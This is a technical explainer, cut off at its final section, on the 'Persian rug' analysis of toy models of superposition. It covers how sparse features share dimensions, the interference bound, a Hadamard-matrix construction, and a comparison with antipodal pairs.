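# The "Persian rug" solution of toy models of superposition

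## The toy model and what was left to solve

The toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then approximately reconstructs the original. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The "Persian rug" solution is a mathematical account of how well this network performs when it has very many features, all alike. Aditya Cowsik, Kfir Dolev and Alex Infanger posted it as *The Persian Rug* on 15 October 2024. They reduced the network's error to a formula in three numbers. The name comes from the carpet-like pattern in a weight matrix that they built by hand.

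### Features and superposition

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's dimension. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. This is easiest when each position in the list (a neuron) corresponds to one recognisable property of the input. For instance, some neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

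*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed one explanation. Suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space that need not line up with any neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network that uses the almost perpendicular ones can store far more features than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, the readings of the others shift slightly away from zero. If features are rare, two of them are seldom active at once, so interference does little harm.

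*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network could spread ten features over ten neurons in ten perpendicular directions. Every neuron would then respond to every feature without any superposition.

Where superposition occurs, it interferes with several methods. One is to find a meaningful direction, subtract it and search what remains, but with superposition the subtraction also removes parts of other features. Simple similarity checks become less reliable too. Someone worried about deception might compare a network's activations with those from known deceptive examples, but unrelated features can overlap enough to give a false match. Elhage and colleagues cared about this mainly for safety. They wanted to list all of a network's features, as a step towards showing that it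 contains no mechanism of some harmful kind. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still describes interference as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model.

A stored feature is useful only to the extent that something can read it back accurately. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore takes the main theoretical question to be how wide a layer must be for accurate readout, and with which decoder. Experimenters can measure this accuracy directly in the toy model because they make up the features themselves, but not in a real network, where the true features are unknown.

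### The model of 2022

The input is a vector x of n_s numbers, and from here on a feature is simply one coordinate of this vector. Each coordinate is non-zero with a small probability p, the feature probability, and when it is non-zero its value is uniform between 0 and 1. (Elhage and colleagues write S for the chance of a zero, so p = 1 − S.) An encoder matrix W_in compresses x into n_d hidden numbers, with n_d smaller than n_s. A decoder matrix W_out expands these back to n_s numbers. The network then adds a bias to each number and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero:

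output = ReLU(W_out W_in x + b)

In the 2022 version, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder (tied weights), so the network reads feature i along the same direction w_i that stores it. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

An example with two features and one hidden dimension shows what the ReLU does. Let the encoder be [1, −1] and the bias zero. The hidden number is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the values before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The first is already correct. The second is interference from x₁, and the ReLU corrects it by setting it to zero. A linear decoder would have left it at −0.8. Errors arise only when both features are active. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are too low by 0.5.

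Two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension form an antipodal pair. When both features are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two values, and the square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss, summed over both outputs, is p²/3. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to x₁ and always output the mean, p/2, for x₂. The loss is then the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4. The pair has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, its loss is 0.0033, compared with 0.0308 for the alternative.

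### What training produced

Trained networks behave much as this sum suggests. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues put five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three, as principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method of compression, would do. When the features were zero 80% of the time, the network represented the four most important as two antipodal pairs and still dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and 80 in 20, also moved from PCA-like solutions to superposition as the features became sparser. The versions without a ReLU kept the PCA-like solutions at every sparsity tested.

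The order of events has an explanation in the loss. If exactly one feature i is active, with value 1, and all importances are equal, the error is

(1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j)²

The first term rewards the network for representing the feature. The second is the interference with every other output, and it is zero wherever the dot product plus the bias is zero or less. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss in this case, which favours opposite directions. A pentagon cannot avoid positive interference, because neighbouring corners are only 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31 at unit length. The trained networks compensated with a slightly negative bias, which removes small positive values, and somewhat longer vectors, which offset what the bias subtracts from the active feature.

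In the experiment closest to the later theory, all 400 features were equally important and equally rare, and the network had 30 hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues counted the features the network had stored by summing the squared lengths |w_i|², since a stored feature has a length near 1 and an ignored one a length near 0. Dividing the 30 dimensions by this sum gives the number of dimensions per feature. As features became rarer, that number plateaued at 1 and again at 1/2 instead of falling smoothly. At 1/2, the features formed antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

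A finer measure gives each feature its own share of a dimension, |w_i|² divided by Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)², where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. For a member of an antipodal pair this is 1/(1 + 1). The shares clustered at a handful of fractions, and each fraction belongs to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
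| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The larger network had thus split its 30 dimensions into small perpendicular blocks of a few features each, and features in different blocks do not interfere. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar plots with little trouble. But Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly specific to their model, and two of them later found that the shapes were cleaner when more features had to share the space and when training ran longer.

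### The missing formula

A list of shapes describes how features sit relative to one another, but it doesn't give or explain the reconstruction error for a given number of features, number of dimensions and feature probability. In 2022 exact answers existed only for tiny cases. Elhage and colleagues had closed formulas for a few natural arrangements of two features in one dimension and three features in two dimensions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature case for arbitrary weights, though without a bias. He found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed. When features are common and both are important, the two weights can settle near the same value, 1/√2, instead of at opposite values. The paper's list of open questions includes "Are there any models of superposition which have a closed-form solution?"

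The analysis with one active feature does not extend to large numbers of features, because on average p·n_s features are active at once. With p = 0.01, that is four features out of 400 or a hundred out of 10,000, so each output may receive interference from many sources together. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) separates two regimes by the number of active features and the number of dimensions. When both are small, the solution depends on the geometry of a handful of vectors, and polytopes appear. When both are large, existing analyses are statistical and depend on the total size of the overlaps. The second regime may be easier to analyze, because a sum of many small contributions is often easier to describe than a sum of three or four.

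### The setting of 2024 and its linear baseline

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger worked in that second regime. Their network has the same form as before, output = ReLU(W_out W_in x + b). Each feature x_i is drawn uniformly from [0, 1] with probability p and is 0 otherwise. All features are independent and equally important. The number of features n_s is large, while the compression ratio r = n_d/n_s and the feature probability p stay fixed. They minimise the loss per feature, which is the expected squared error averaged over all n_s outputs.

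This model differs from most of the 2022 experiments in two ways. All features are equally important, so relabeling them doesn't change the problem. The encoder and decoder are also separate matrices. The output depends on them only through their product W = W_out W_in, which can be any n_s by n_s matrix of rank at most n_d, whereas tied weights force it to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Every tied network is also an allowed untied one, so untying the weights cannot raise the lowest achievable loss.

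Any solution needs something to beat, and the natural baseline is the same network without the ReLU. Each coordinate has mean p/2, which the bias can supply, and variance p/3 − p²/4. The matrix W then has to recover as much of the total variance as its rank permits. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short argument for tied weights. An eigenvalue λ of W recovers a fraction 2λ − λ² of one coordinate's variance. This is at most 1, at λ = 1, and at most n_d eigenvalues are non-zero. Untying the weights changes nothing here, because no matrix of rank n_d comes closer to the identity. A linear network therefore recovers n_d coordinates' worth of variance out of n_s, and its best loss per feature is

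(1 − r)(p/3 − p²/4)

A ReLU network without superposition does no better. It can reproduce n_d features perfectly and output the mean for the rest, and the formula Guo and colleagues derive for this case reduces to the same expression for the data used here. They also show that such a network is never optimal when features are rare, because adding one more feature as the antipodal partner of an existing one removes error proportional to p and adds error proportional to p², as in the two-feature example.

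How much a nonlinearity can reduce the loss depends on which nonlinearity is used. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved bounds for a variant of the toy model that has no bias, feature values symmetric around zero, and a power function in place of the ReLU. With a cubic function and sufficiently rare features, the achievable reduction in total loss grows as p·n_d³, compared with p·n_d for a linear network. Their theorem requires more than n_d³ features and does not cover the ReLU, so it does not provide the missing formula.

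With p = 0.1 and r = 1/4, say 1,000 features in 250 dimensions, outputting the mean for every feature gives a loss of 0.0308 per feature. The best linear network reduces this to 0.0231. Using the 250 dimensions for 250 antipodal pairs and outputting the mean for the other 500 features reduces the average loss to 0.0163. The loss is p²/6, or 0.0017, for each paired feature and still 0.0308 for each of the others.

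## Reducing the loss to three numbers

With 1,000 features in 250 dimensions, antipodal pairs still leave half the features unstored, and a large network may learn a better solution. To see what training produces, Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on a grid of feature probabilities p and compression ratios r, with the number of features n_s ranging from 128 to 8,192. They used the Adam optimiser with batches of 1,024 inputs, and stopped each run once the average loss over the latest 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100.

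### What large trained networks have in common

Row i of the product matrix W, together with the bias b_i, determines output i. The diagonal entry W_ii carries feature i to its own output, and the off-diagonal entries bring in the other features as interference. Four regularities became sharper as n_s grew:

1. The diagonal entries approached a common value.
2. The biases also approached a common value, which was negative.
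3. The mean and variance of the interference became the same in every row.
4. The off-diagonal weight in each row spread over many entries, so that the interference should look Gaussian.

(The paper states these for the limit n_d/n_s → ∞. This must be a slip for n_s → ∞, since n_d is smaller than n_s.)

In a network with 512 features and p = 4.5%, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01, while the off-diagonal entries were much smaller and scattered around zero. If feature i has the value u and no other feature is active, output i is about 1.29u − 0.18, or zero if that is negative. The output is therefore zero when u is below 0.14, correct when u is 0.62, and 1.11 when u is 1.

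Cowsik and colleagues call this pattern a statistical permutation symmetry. Under an exact symmetry, relabelling the features would leave W unchanged, which requires all the off-diagonal entries to be equal as well. Such a matrix has rank n_s or n_s − 1, except in the useless case where all its entries are the same and every output receives the same signal. A network that compresses by more than one dimension cannot reach that rank, so the individual entries in its rows have to differ, even though the rows can share summary statistics.

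Small networks fit the pattern less well. At n_s = 128, the diagonal entries varied considerably within a network, particularly when p and r were both small. Cowsik and colleagues suspect that with so few entries per row, the total interference differs between outputs. The biases varied in mostly the same cases, because a row with a larger diagonal entry needs a larger bias. By n_s = 8,192, the variance of the interference was nearly identical across rows.

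### From a matrix to a, b and σ

Before any simplification, output i is

ReLU(W_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} W_ij x_j + b_i)

The first two regularities allow us to write a for every W_ii and b for every b_i. Dividing the sum by a gives the interference, ν_i = (1/a) Σ_{j≠i} W_ij x_j, and the output becomes

ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b)

Each feature has mean p/2 and variance p/3 − p²/4, so ν_i has mean (p/2)(1/a) Σ_{j≠i} W_ij and variance

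σ² = (p/3 − p²/4)(1/a²) Σ_{j≠i} W_ij²

The mean of ν_i only shifts the output by a constant, so from here on we include that shift in the bias b and take ν_i to have mean zero. The third regularity makes the shift and σ the same for all outputs.

Suppose ν_i is Gaussian. Its mean and variance describe it completely, so the off-diagonal entries of a row affect the loss only through their sum and sum of squares. For n_s = 8,192, the loss depends on the roughly 67 million entries of W and the biases only through a, b and σ.

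The features are independent and the interference ν_i leaves out x_i, so ν_i is independent of x_i. The interference terms at two different outputs are not independent of each other, since the same active features cause both, but this doesn't affect the loss, which sums the squared error at each output.

Splitting the expected squared error by whether the feature is inactive or active with some value u gives the loss per feature:

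L = (1 − p) E[ReLU(aν + b)²] + p E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²]

The network can choose a and b freely. It cannot make σ as small as it likes, because W has rank at most n_d.

### What the bias costs

When features are rare, the first term covers nearly all outputs. A negative b reduces this term, as in the pentagon, but also lowers the active outputs.

To see the sizes involved, set a = 1 and b = −tσ. The expected squared error of an inactive output is then σ²[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)], where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For an active output it is at most σ² + b², or (1 + t²)σ². That is the error without the ReLU, which can only help here because it replaces negative outputs by zero and the true value is never negative. With p = 4.5%, in units of σ²:

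| Bias | Inactive output | Active output (at most) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.52 |
| −σ | 0.075 | 2 | 0.16 |
| −2σ | 0.006 | 5 | 0.23 |
| −3σ | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.45 |

The best bias in this simplified calculation is about −1.2σ. In their analysis of large networks, Guo and colleagues also find a bias of roughly minus one standard deviation of the interference.

Fixing a at 1 is not quite optimal, because a larger a can restore some of what the bias removes from active outputs. Cowsik and colleagues find the best a exactly. Write the bias as b = ac. For positive a, the ReLU lets a factor out, so the output is az with z = ReLU(x + ν + c), and the loss is

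E[(x − az)²] = E[x²] − 2a E[xz] + a² E[z²]

This is a quadratic in a, with its minimum at

a = E[xz] / E[z²]

This is ordinary linear regression, where a is the slope of the least-squares line through the origin that predicts the feature x from z. The slope is always positive because neither x nor z can be negative. A negative c makes z too small when the feature is active, which raises the slope above 1. Interference adds to E[z²] and lowers the slope, as noise in a predictor does in any regression. The diagonal of 1.29 in the 512-feature network suggests that the negative c had the stronger effect there.

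Substituting this value of a back into the loss, and using E[x²] = p/3, leaves

L = p/3 − (E[xz])² / E[z²]

For a given σ, finding the best network of this kind is then a numerical search over the single number c.

### Why interference counts as noise

The formula treats ν as random, although the input determines it completely. This is legitimate because output i depends only on the sum x_i + ν_i. If the sum is 0.5, the feature may be 0.5 with no interference, 0.4 with interference of 0.1, or inactive with interference of 0.5. Output i is the same in all three cases, so at best it is an estimate of x_i based on the sum.

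A decoder that used all n_d hidden numbers together could do better. In compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, linear programming can recover a sufficiently sparse signal exactly. Engineers in that field have long used the same noise model for simpler decoders. In *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009) compress a sparse vector x to n measurements with a random matrix A. Multiplying the result by the transpose of A gives x plus an error, (AᵀA − I)x. They model this error as independent Gaussian noise with variance ‖x‖²/n in every coordinate, then use a threshold to set small values to zero.

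Donoho and colleagues' decoder repeats the procedure many times. Plain repeated thresholding does not perform as the simple noise picture predicts, so they had to add a correction term. The toy network avoids this problem because it makes only one pass. But its weights are trained rather than drawn at random, so we have to check whether its interference is close to Gaussian.

The formula in a, b and σ also relies on the features being independent. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference behaves as unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. When they are correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal, an effect the formula does not include.

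### When the Gaussian step holds

A sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian if no few of them dominate. To test for this, Cowsik and colleagues computed, for each network,

Λ = max_i Σ_{j≠i} |W_ij|³ / (Σ_{j≠i} W_ij²)^{3/2}

If a row has k off-diagonal entries of equal size and the rest are zero, the ratio for that row is 1/√k. In an antipodal pair, each feature interferes with only one other, so Λ = 1. In a regular pentagon, Λ = 0.61. Adding more pairs or pentagons in perpendicular dimensions doesn't lower these values, so the Gaussian step would fail for the antipodal networks that Elhage and colleagues found with 400 features, and for networks of any size with the same geometry. In the 2024 experiments, only the networks trained at large p had nearly even off-diagonal entries at small n_s, but the geometry changed as n_s increased, and Λ fell towards zero across the whole grid.

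Λ uses only the weights, though, and the interference also depends on how often features are active. Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem covers independent terms of unequal size. It guarantees a Gaussian limit when the sum of the terms' third absolute central moments, divided by the 3/2 power of their total variance, tends to zero. The terms here are W_ij x_j, so this ratio is the weight ratio above multiplied by

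E|x − p/2|³ / (p/3 − p²/4)^{3/2}

For small p, the numerator is about p/4 and the variance is about p/3, so the extra factor is about 1.3/√p. With evenly spread weights, the full Lyapunov ratio is therefore about 1.3/√(p·n_s), which is small only if p·n_s, the average number of active features, is large.

Inactive features add nothing to the sum. If p·n_s = 1, all the other features are inactive about 37% of the time, and the interference is then exactly zero. Its distribution therefore has a spike at zero, so it isn't Gaussian, however evenly the weights are spread.

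Tyurin (2009), in *New estimates of the convergence rate in the Lyapunov theorem*, proved a bound on the remaining error. The cumulative probabilities of the sum and of the matching Gaussian differ nowhere by more than 0.5606 times the Lyapunov ratio. For off-diagonal entries of equal size this gives:

| p | n_s | Active features on average | Lyapunov ratio | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
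| 4.5% | 512 | 23 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 4.5% | 8,192 | 369 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 8,192 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

These are worst-case bounds, and the actual gaps may be much smaller. But uneven entries raise the ratio (by a factor of about 1.6 if the entries are normally distributed). The loss is also sensitive to the tail of the distribution, because an inactive output produces an error only when the interference exceeds the size of the bias. If the interference is Gaussian and the bias is −2σ, this happens 2.3% of the time, so a gap of 0.04 could change the first term of the loss considerably.

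The limit that Cowsik and colleagues take is unaffected. It holds p fixed while n_s grows, so the factor 1.3/√p stays constant and convergence depends on Λ. The fourth moment of ν/σ also stays bounded, so the expected squared errors converge along with the probabilities. However, n_s has to grow before p shrinks. A tenfold drop in p requires ten times as many features to keep the same Lyapunov ratio. Guo and colleagues include this requirement in their large-network limit, where the number of active features is much greater than 1 but much smaller than the number of hidden dimensions.

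Taking the limits in the opposite order leads to a different problem. If n_s stays fixed while p goes to zero, inputs with two or more active features become negligible. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, assume from the start that exactly one feature is active, and they also obtain a closed formula for the loss. Their network has tied weights, so the entry W_ij is the dot product w_i·w_j. When feature j is active and b_i is zero or negative, the expected squared error at another output i is

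(w_i·w_j + b_i)³ / (3 w_i·w_j)

if w_i·w_j is greater than −b_i, and zero otherwise. Here the individual entries matter. Compare a row with a hundred off-diagonal entries of 0.1 to one with twenty-five entries of 0.2. Their sums of squares are equal, so with many active features both rows give the same σ. With one active feature and a bias of −0.1, the first row causes no interference error at all, while the second does.

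This may explain what Olah and colleagues saw when they trained networks similar to the 400-feature networks from 2022 until they converged. At p = 0.25 they saw pentagons. At p = 0.001 they saw no clean geometry, but the interference weights stayed below some upper limit. At that p, a network with 400 features has only 0.4 active on average, and when features are active one at a time, keeping all of these weights below −b removes the interference error.

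Chen and colleagues studied two hidden dimensions in most detail. With six features, the regular pentagon (which ignores one feature) and the regular hexagon are both critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Their losses per feature are 0.0115 and 0.0080. Training can stay near one such polygon before the loss drops suddenly and the vectors rearrange into another. Chen and colleagues call their setting the high-sparsity limit. Cowsik and colleagues use the same term for small p, but in their 2024 analysis the number of active features goes to infinity before p becomes small.

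## Building the Persian rug matrix and testing whether it is optimal

Cowsik and colleagues proved how small σ can be when W has rank at most n_d, and built a matrix that reaches this minimum.

### The smallest possible interference

Dividing W by a makes every diagonal entry 1 and leaves the interference unchanged. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is then n_s. It also equals the sum of the rescaled matrix's eigenvalues, at most n_d of which are non-zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if n_d numbers add up to n_s, their squares add up to at least n_s²/n_d.

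In a symmetric matrix, the squared entries have the same total as the squared eigenvalues. In any other matrix their total is at least as large. (A rotation can make W triangular, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal. It preserves the total, and entries above the diagonal can only add to it.) Therefore

Σ_{i,j} W_ij² ≥ n_s²/n_d

The diagonal contributes n_s to this total. The rest comes to at least n_s/n_d − 1 per row, and multiplying by the variance of one feature gives

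σ² ≥ ((4p − 3p²)/12)(n_s/n_d − 1)

The first factor is p/3 − p²/4 written as one fraction. The bound is on the average of σ² over the rows, but under statistical permutation symmetry every row has the same σ. With p = 0.1 and r = 1/4, σ is at least 0.30, which is large for features that average 0.5 when active.

Equality holds when W is symmetric and its n_d non-zero eigenvalues are all equal. W is then n_s/n_d times an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of the input in some n_d-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. None of its eigenvalues are negative, so a network with tied weights can also reach the minimum.

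Lloyd Welch proved a closely related bound in 1974. Among n_s unit vectors in n_d dimensions, at least one pair has a squared dot product of at least (n_s − n_d)/(n_d(n_s − 1)). Unit vectors form a tight frame, which covers all directions evenly, when the sum of their squared dot products is as small as possible. The shapes that trained networks produced in 2022 are tight frames as well. In a regular pentagon, for example, the squared off-diagonal entries of each row add up to 5/2 − 1 = 1.5.

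Trained networks seem to come close to this minimum. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 networks with tied weights, 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. They computed each feature's share of a dimension, the measure from 2022, which is equal to W_ii²/Σ_j W_ij². The shares added up to nearly n_d, the largest possible total. A row's interference has variance (p/3 − p²/4)(1/share − 1), so σ is at its minimum if all features have the same share, r.

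Equal shares are an additional condition. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the shares add up to exactly n_d, the features split into one or more tight frames in perpendicular subspaces, which can hold different numbers of features per dimension. For example, a network that stores some features in antipodal pairs and others alone reaches the full total, but its rows differ in σ.

### Choosing rows of a Hadamard matrix

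To reach the bound with identical rows, we need a projection whose diagonal entries are all equal. Cowsik and colleagues obtained one from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular. Let n_s be a power of two, number the rows and columns from 0 to n_s − 1, and write these numbers in binary. Then

H_ij = (−1)^(number of positions where i and j both have a 1)

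For n_s = 4, the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

The paper's printed definition uses bitwise XOR, which marks the positions where i and j differ, instead of AND, which marks those where both have a 1. This must be a slip, because with XOR each entry is a sign that depends only on i times a sign that depends only on j. All rows would then be the same up to sign, and the matrix would have rank one.

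The Persian rug matrix uses a set S of n_d rows:

R_ij = (1/n_d) Σ_{k in S} H_ik H_kj

The encoder consists of the chosen rows, so each hidden number adds or subtracts every feature. The decoder is the encoder's transpose divided by n_d. Each diagonal entry of R is an average of n_d ones, so it equals 1. The rows of H are perpendicular and have squared length n_s, so R² = (n_s/n_d)R. This makes R a projection multiplied by n_s/n_d, so R reaches the minimum σ for every choice of S.

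The pattern comes from a property of the signs. In the product H_ik H_kj, a position where both i and j have a 1 contributes two factors that cancel, so only positions where i and j differ matter. R_ij therefore depends only on i XOR j. Two consequences follow:

- Every row contains the same numbers in a different order. The rows have exactly the same mean, variance and every other summary statistic, even in a small matrix.
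- Flipping the same binary digit in both i and j leaves R_ij unchanged. If we cut the matrix into quarters, the top left quarter equals the bottom right, and the top right equals the bottom left. Each quarter divides in the same way, down to single entries, which produces the repeated motifs of a carpet.

The paper's picture uses n_s = 256, n_d = 40 and a randomly chosen S. Each off-diagonal entry is an average of 40 signs, typically about 0.15 in size, and the squares of these entries sum to 256/40 − 1 = 5.4 in each row. At p = 0.01 this gives σ ≈ 0.13. Only 2.6 features would be active on average, too few for the interference to be Gaussian, so testing the loss formula at this p requires a larger matrix.

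Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use a related matrix in their proof for power functions. When n_d is a power of two, their matrix also consists of n_d rows of a Hadamard matrix, but they choose the rows by an algebraic rule. For the cubic function, this rule keeps every off-diagonal entry at or below 4/√n_d, even with n_d³ features. They think gradient descent is unlikely to find such a structured solution. Training is easier when the interference is Gaussian, because any matrix with the right summary statistics has the same loss.

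### The match with trained networks

Cowsik and colleagues optimised a and b numerically for the rug matrix and plotted its loss against r, alongside those of trained networks and the best linear network. The rug and the trained networks had essentially the same curve, which stayed well below the linear network's until r was close to 1.

This is good evidence that the individual weights hardly matter. A network with 256 features and 40 hidden dimensions has 20,480 weights in its encoder and decoder, but the only choice in building a rug matrix of that size is which 40 rows to use.

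Cowsik and colleagues also conclude that trained networks learn "the optimal symmetric algorithm". This conclusion requires that a larger σ always means a larger loss, which they argue informally on the grounds that more noise makes reconstruction harder. It also requires that matrices with the same σ have the same loss. That is true for Gaussian interference but not in general, as we can check on a small example.

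### The same σ with different losses

For n_s = 8, n_d = 4 and S = {1, 2, 4, 7}, R_ij is −1 when j = 7 − i, and every other off-diagonal entry is 0. The features form four exact antipodal pairs: 0 with 7, 1 with 6, 2 with 5, and 3 with 4.

With S = {0, 1, 2, 3}, R_ij is +1 when i and j differ by 4, and every other off-diagonal entry is again 0. Outputs i and i + 4 both receive the sum x_i + x_{i+4}, so the outputs do not show which of the two features is active.

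Both matrices have one off-diagonal entry of size 1 in each row, and hence the same σ. Their losses are very different:

- In an antipodal pair with a = 1 and b = 0, errors arise only when both features are active, and the loss per feature is p²/6.
- In a merged pair, suppose that one feature has the value u and the other is inactive. The best common output is u/2, with a squared error of u²/4 at each output, which averages 1/12. For small p this happens with probability about 2p, so the loss per feature is about p/6.

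Of the 70 ways to choose four rows out of eight, seven give antipodal pairs, seven give merged pairs, and the other 56 give four off-diagonal entries of ±1/2 in each row. At p = 0.01, the merged pairs have a hundred times the loss of the antipodal pairs.

The antipodal construction works at any size. If S is the set of numbers whose binary form has an odd number of ones, then n_d = n_s/2 and each feature i forms a pair with n_s − 1 − i. At this ratio, r = 1/2, the minimum σ² is about p/3 when p is small. With Gaussian interference of that variance, the best decoder has an average squared error of about σ² on an active feature, so the loss is at least about p²/3. This lower bound is twice the loss of the antipodal pairs, and a ReLU network has a higher loss than the best decoder.

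The pairs do better because their interference is usually absent. At p = 0.01, a feature's partner is inactive 99% of the time. When the partner is active, its contribution is negative, so the ReLU removes it if the feature itself is inactive. Gaussian interference with the same variance slightly disturbs every output and is positive half the time.

Below r = 1/2 there are more pairs than dimensions, so the pairs cannot all have a dimension to themselves. They can overlap, however. Choose S at random from the numbers with an odd number of ones. Flipping every binary digit of j then reverses the sign of H_kj for every k in S, so each feature still has an exact opposite. The partner contributes 1 to the row's sum of squares, which is 1/r − 1 in total. The interference from all the other features is still approximately Gaussian in a large network, but its variance is only

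(p/3 − p²/4)(1/r − 2)

The total σ is the same as before. The next table gives the loss per feature in the limit of many features. The values for the Gaussian case and the overlapping pairs at r = 1/4 come from minimising the loss numerically over a and b. The separate pairs at r = 1/2 have a = 1 and b = 0.

| p | r | Gaussian interference | Antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.0064 | 0.0017 |
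| 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.0165 | 0.0134 |
| 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.000094 | 0.000017 |
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.00030 | 0.00022 |

At p = 0.1 and r = 1/4, storing half the features in separate pairs and ignoring the rest gives 0.0163, which is slightly better than the Gaussian solution. The advantage of overlapping pairs shrinks as r falls. At r = 1/100, the partner accounts for only 1/99 of the variance.

*Random Superposition*, a rough unpublished note by Edmonds (2024), considers a similar combination of pairs and random directions for features that are either on or off. With k active features out of n, stored in m dimensions, pairing adds about 2(k/n)² to the error and saves about 4k/m. Edmonds concluded that pairing helps only if m ≥ 2n²/k, but suspected a mistake because this contradicted the 2022 experiments. The inequality is reversed. It should be m ≤ 2n²/k, which holds whenever m is smaller than n. The error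 estimates are crude, but with the inequality corrected they also favour pairs.

The rug with randomly chosen rows is therefore, at best, optimal among solutions with Gaussian interference. Cowsik and colleagues include Gaussian interference in their description of statistical permutation symmetry, so their claim can still hold for those solutions. It does not extend to all networks whose rows share the same diagonal entry, bias and σ, because the antipodal versions meet those conditions and have a lower loss.

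### Whether training finds the better solution

If large trained networks follow the Gaussian curve near r = 1/2, then training has missed a solution whose loss is about a quarter of theirs at p = 0.1 and less than a fifth at p = 0.01. The difference might be hard to see in the loss curves, because on a plot running from 0 to p/3, the gap at r = 1/2 would be 14% of the plot's height at p = 0.1 but only 2% at p = 0.01.

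The weights give clearer evidence. Λ measures how far a few entries dominate a row. It is 1 for separate pairs and at least 0.19 for overlapping pairs at r = 1/4. In the 2024 experiments, Λ fell towards zero as n_s grew, over a grid that included r = 1/2, so the large networks had apparently not formed pairs.

Smaller networks do form antipodal pairs. The 400-feature networks of 2022 did, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a trained toy model in which two pairs of features have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999, where −1 would be exactly opposite. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), toy models switch to antipodal pairs at some sparsity levels, and become less vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) when they do. The smallest networks in the 2024 study had unusually uniform diagonal entries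 near p = 0.1 and r = 1/2. Antipodal pairs would produce this uniformity, but other arrangements could too.

One possible explanation is that pairs become harder to find as networks grow. In a network with 8,192 features, each feature has 8,191 possible partners, and a slight preference for one of them may have little effect on the loss. Training may also have ended too early. A chance stall in the average loss was enough to stop a run, and longer training had made the geometric shapes cleaner in earlier experiments.

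A stable solution also doesn't have to be a good one. Ivanov and colleagues show that sufficiently symmetric tight frames keep the same eigenspaces under exact gradient descent with tied weights. Every Persian rug matrix has the required symmetry, including the one that merges features.

No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison between trained networks and the rug. The 3,200 runs by Ivanov and colleagues come closest in scale and extend to r = 1/2, but the total of the shares cannot distinguish the two solutions, since every feature has a share of 1/2 in both. A more direct test would be to start a large network from the antipodal matrix at r = 1/2, train it alongside randomly initialised networks for much longer, and compare their final losses and Λ.

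## How the loss scales when features are rare, and what follows

For rare features, the minimum interference simplifies to σ² ≈ (p/3)(1/r − 1), or about p/(3r) if r is small too. An active feature averages 0.5, so the ratio of r to p determines how much the interference obscures it.

If r is far below p, σ is large, and the sum x_i + ν_i contains almost no information about x_i. The network can then do little better than always outputting the mean, and the loss per feature stays near p/3. If r is far above p, the loss is much smaller, and two short calculations give a rough estimate of it.

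### An upper bound

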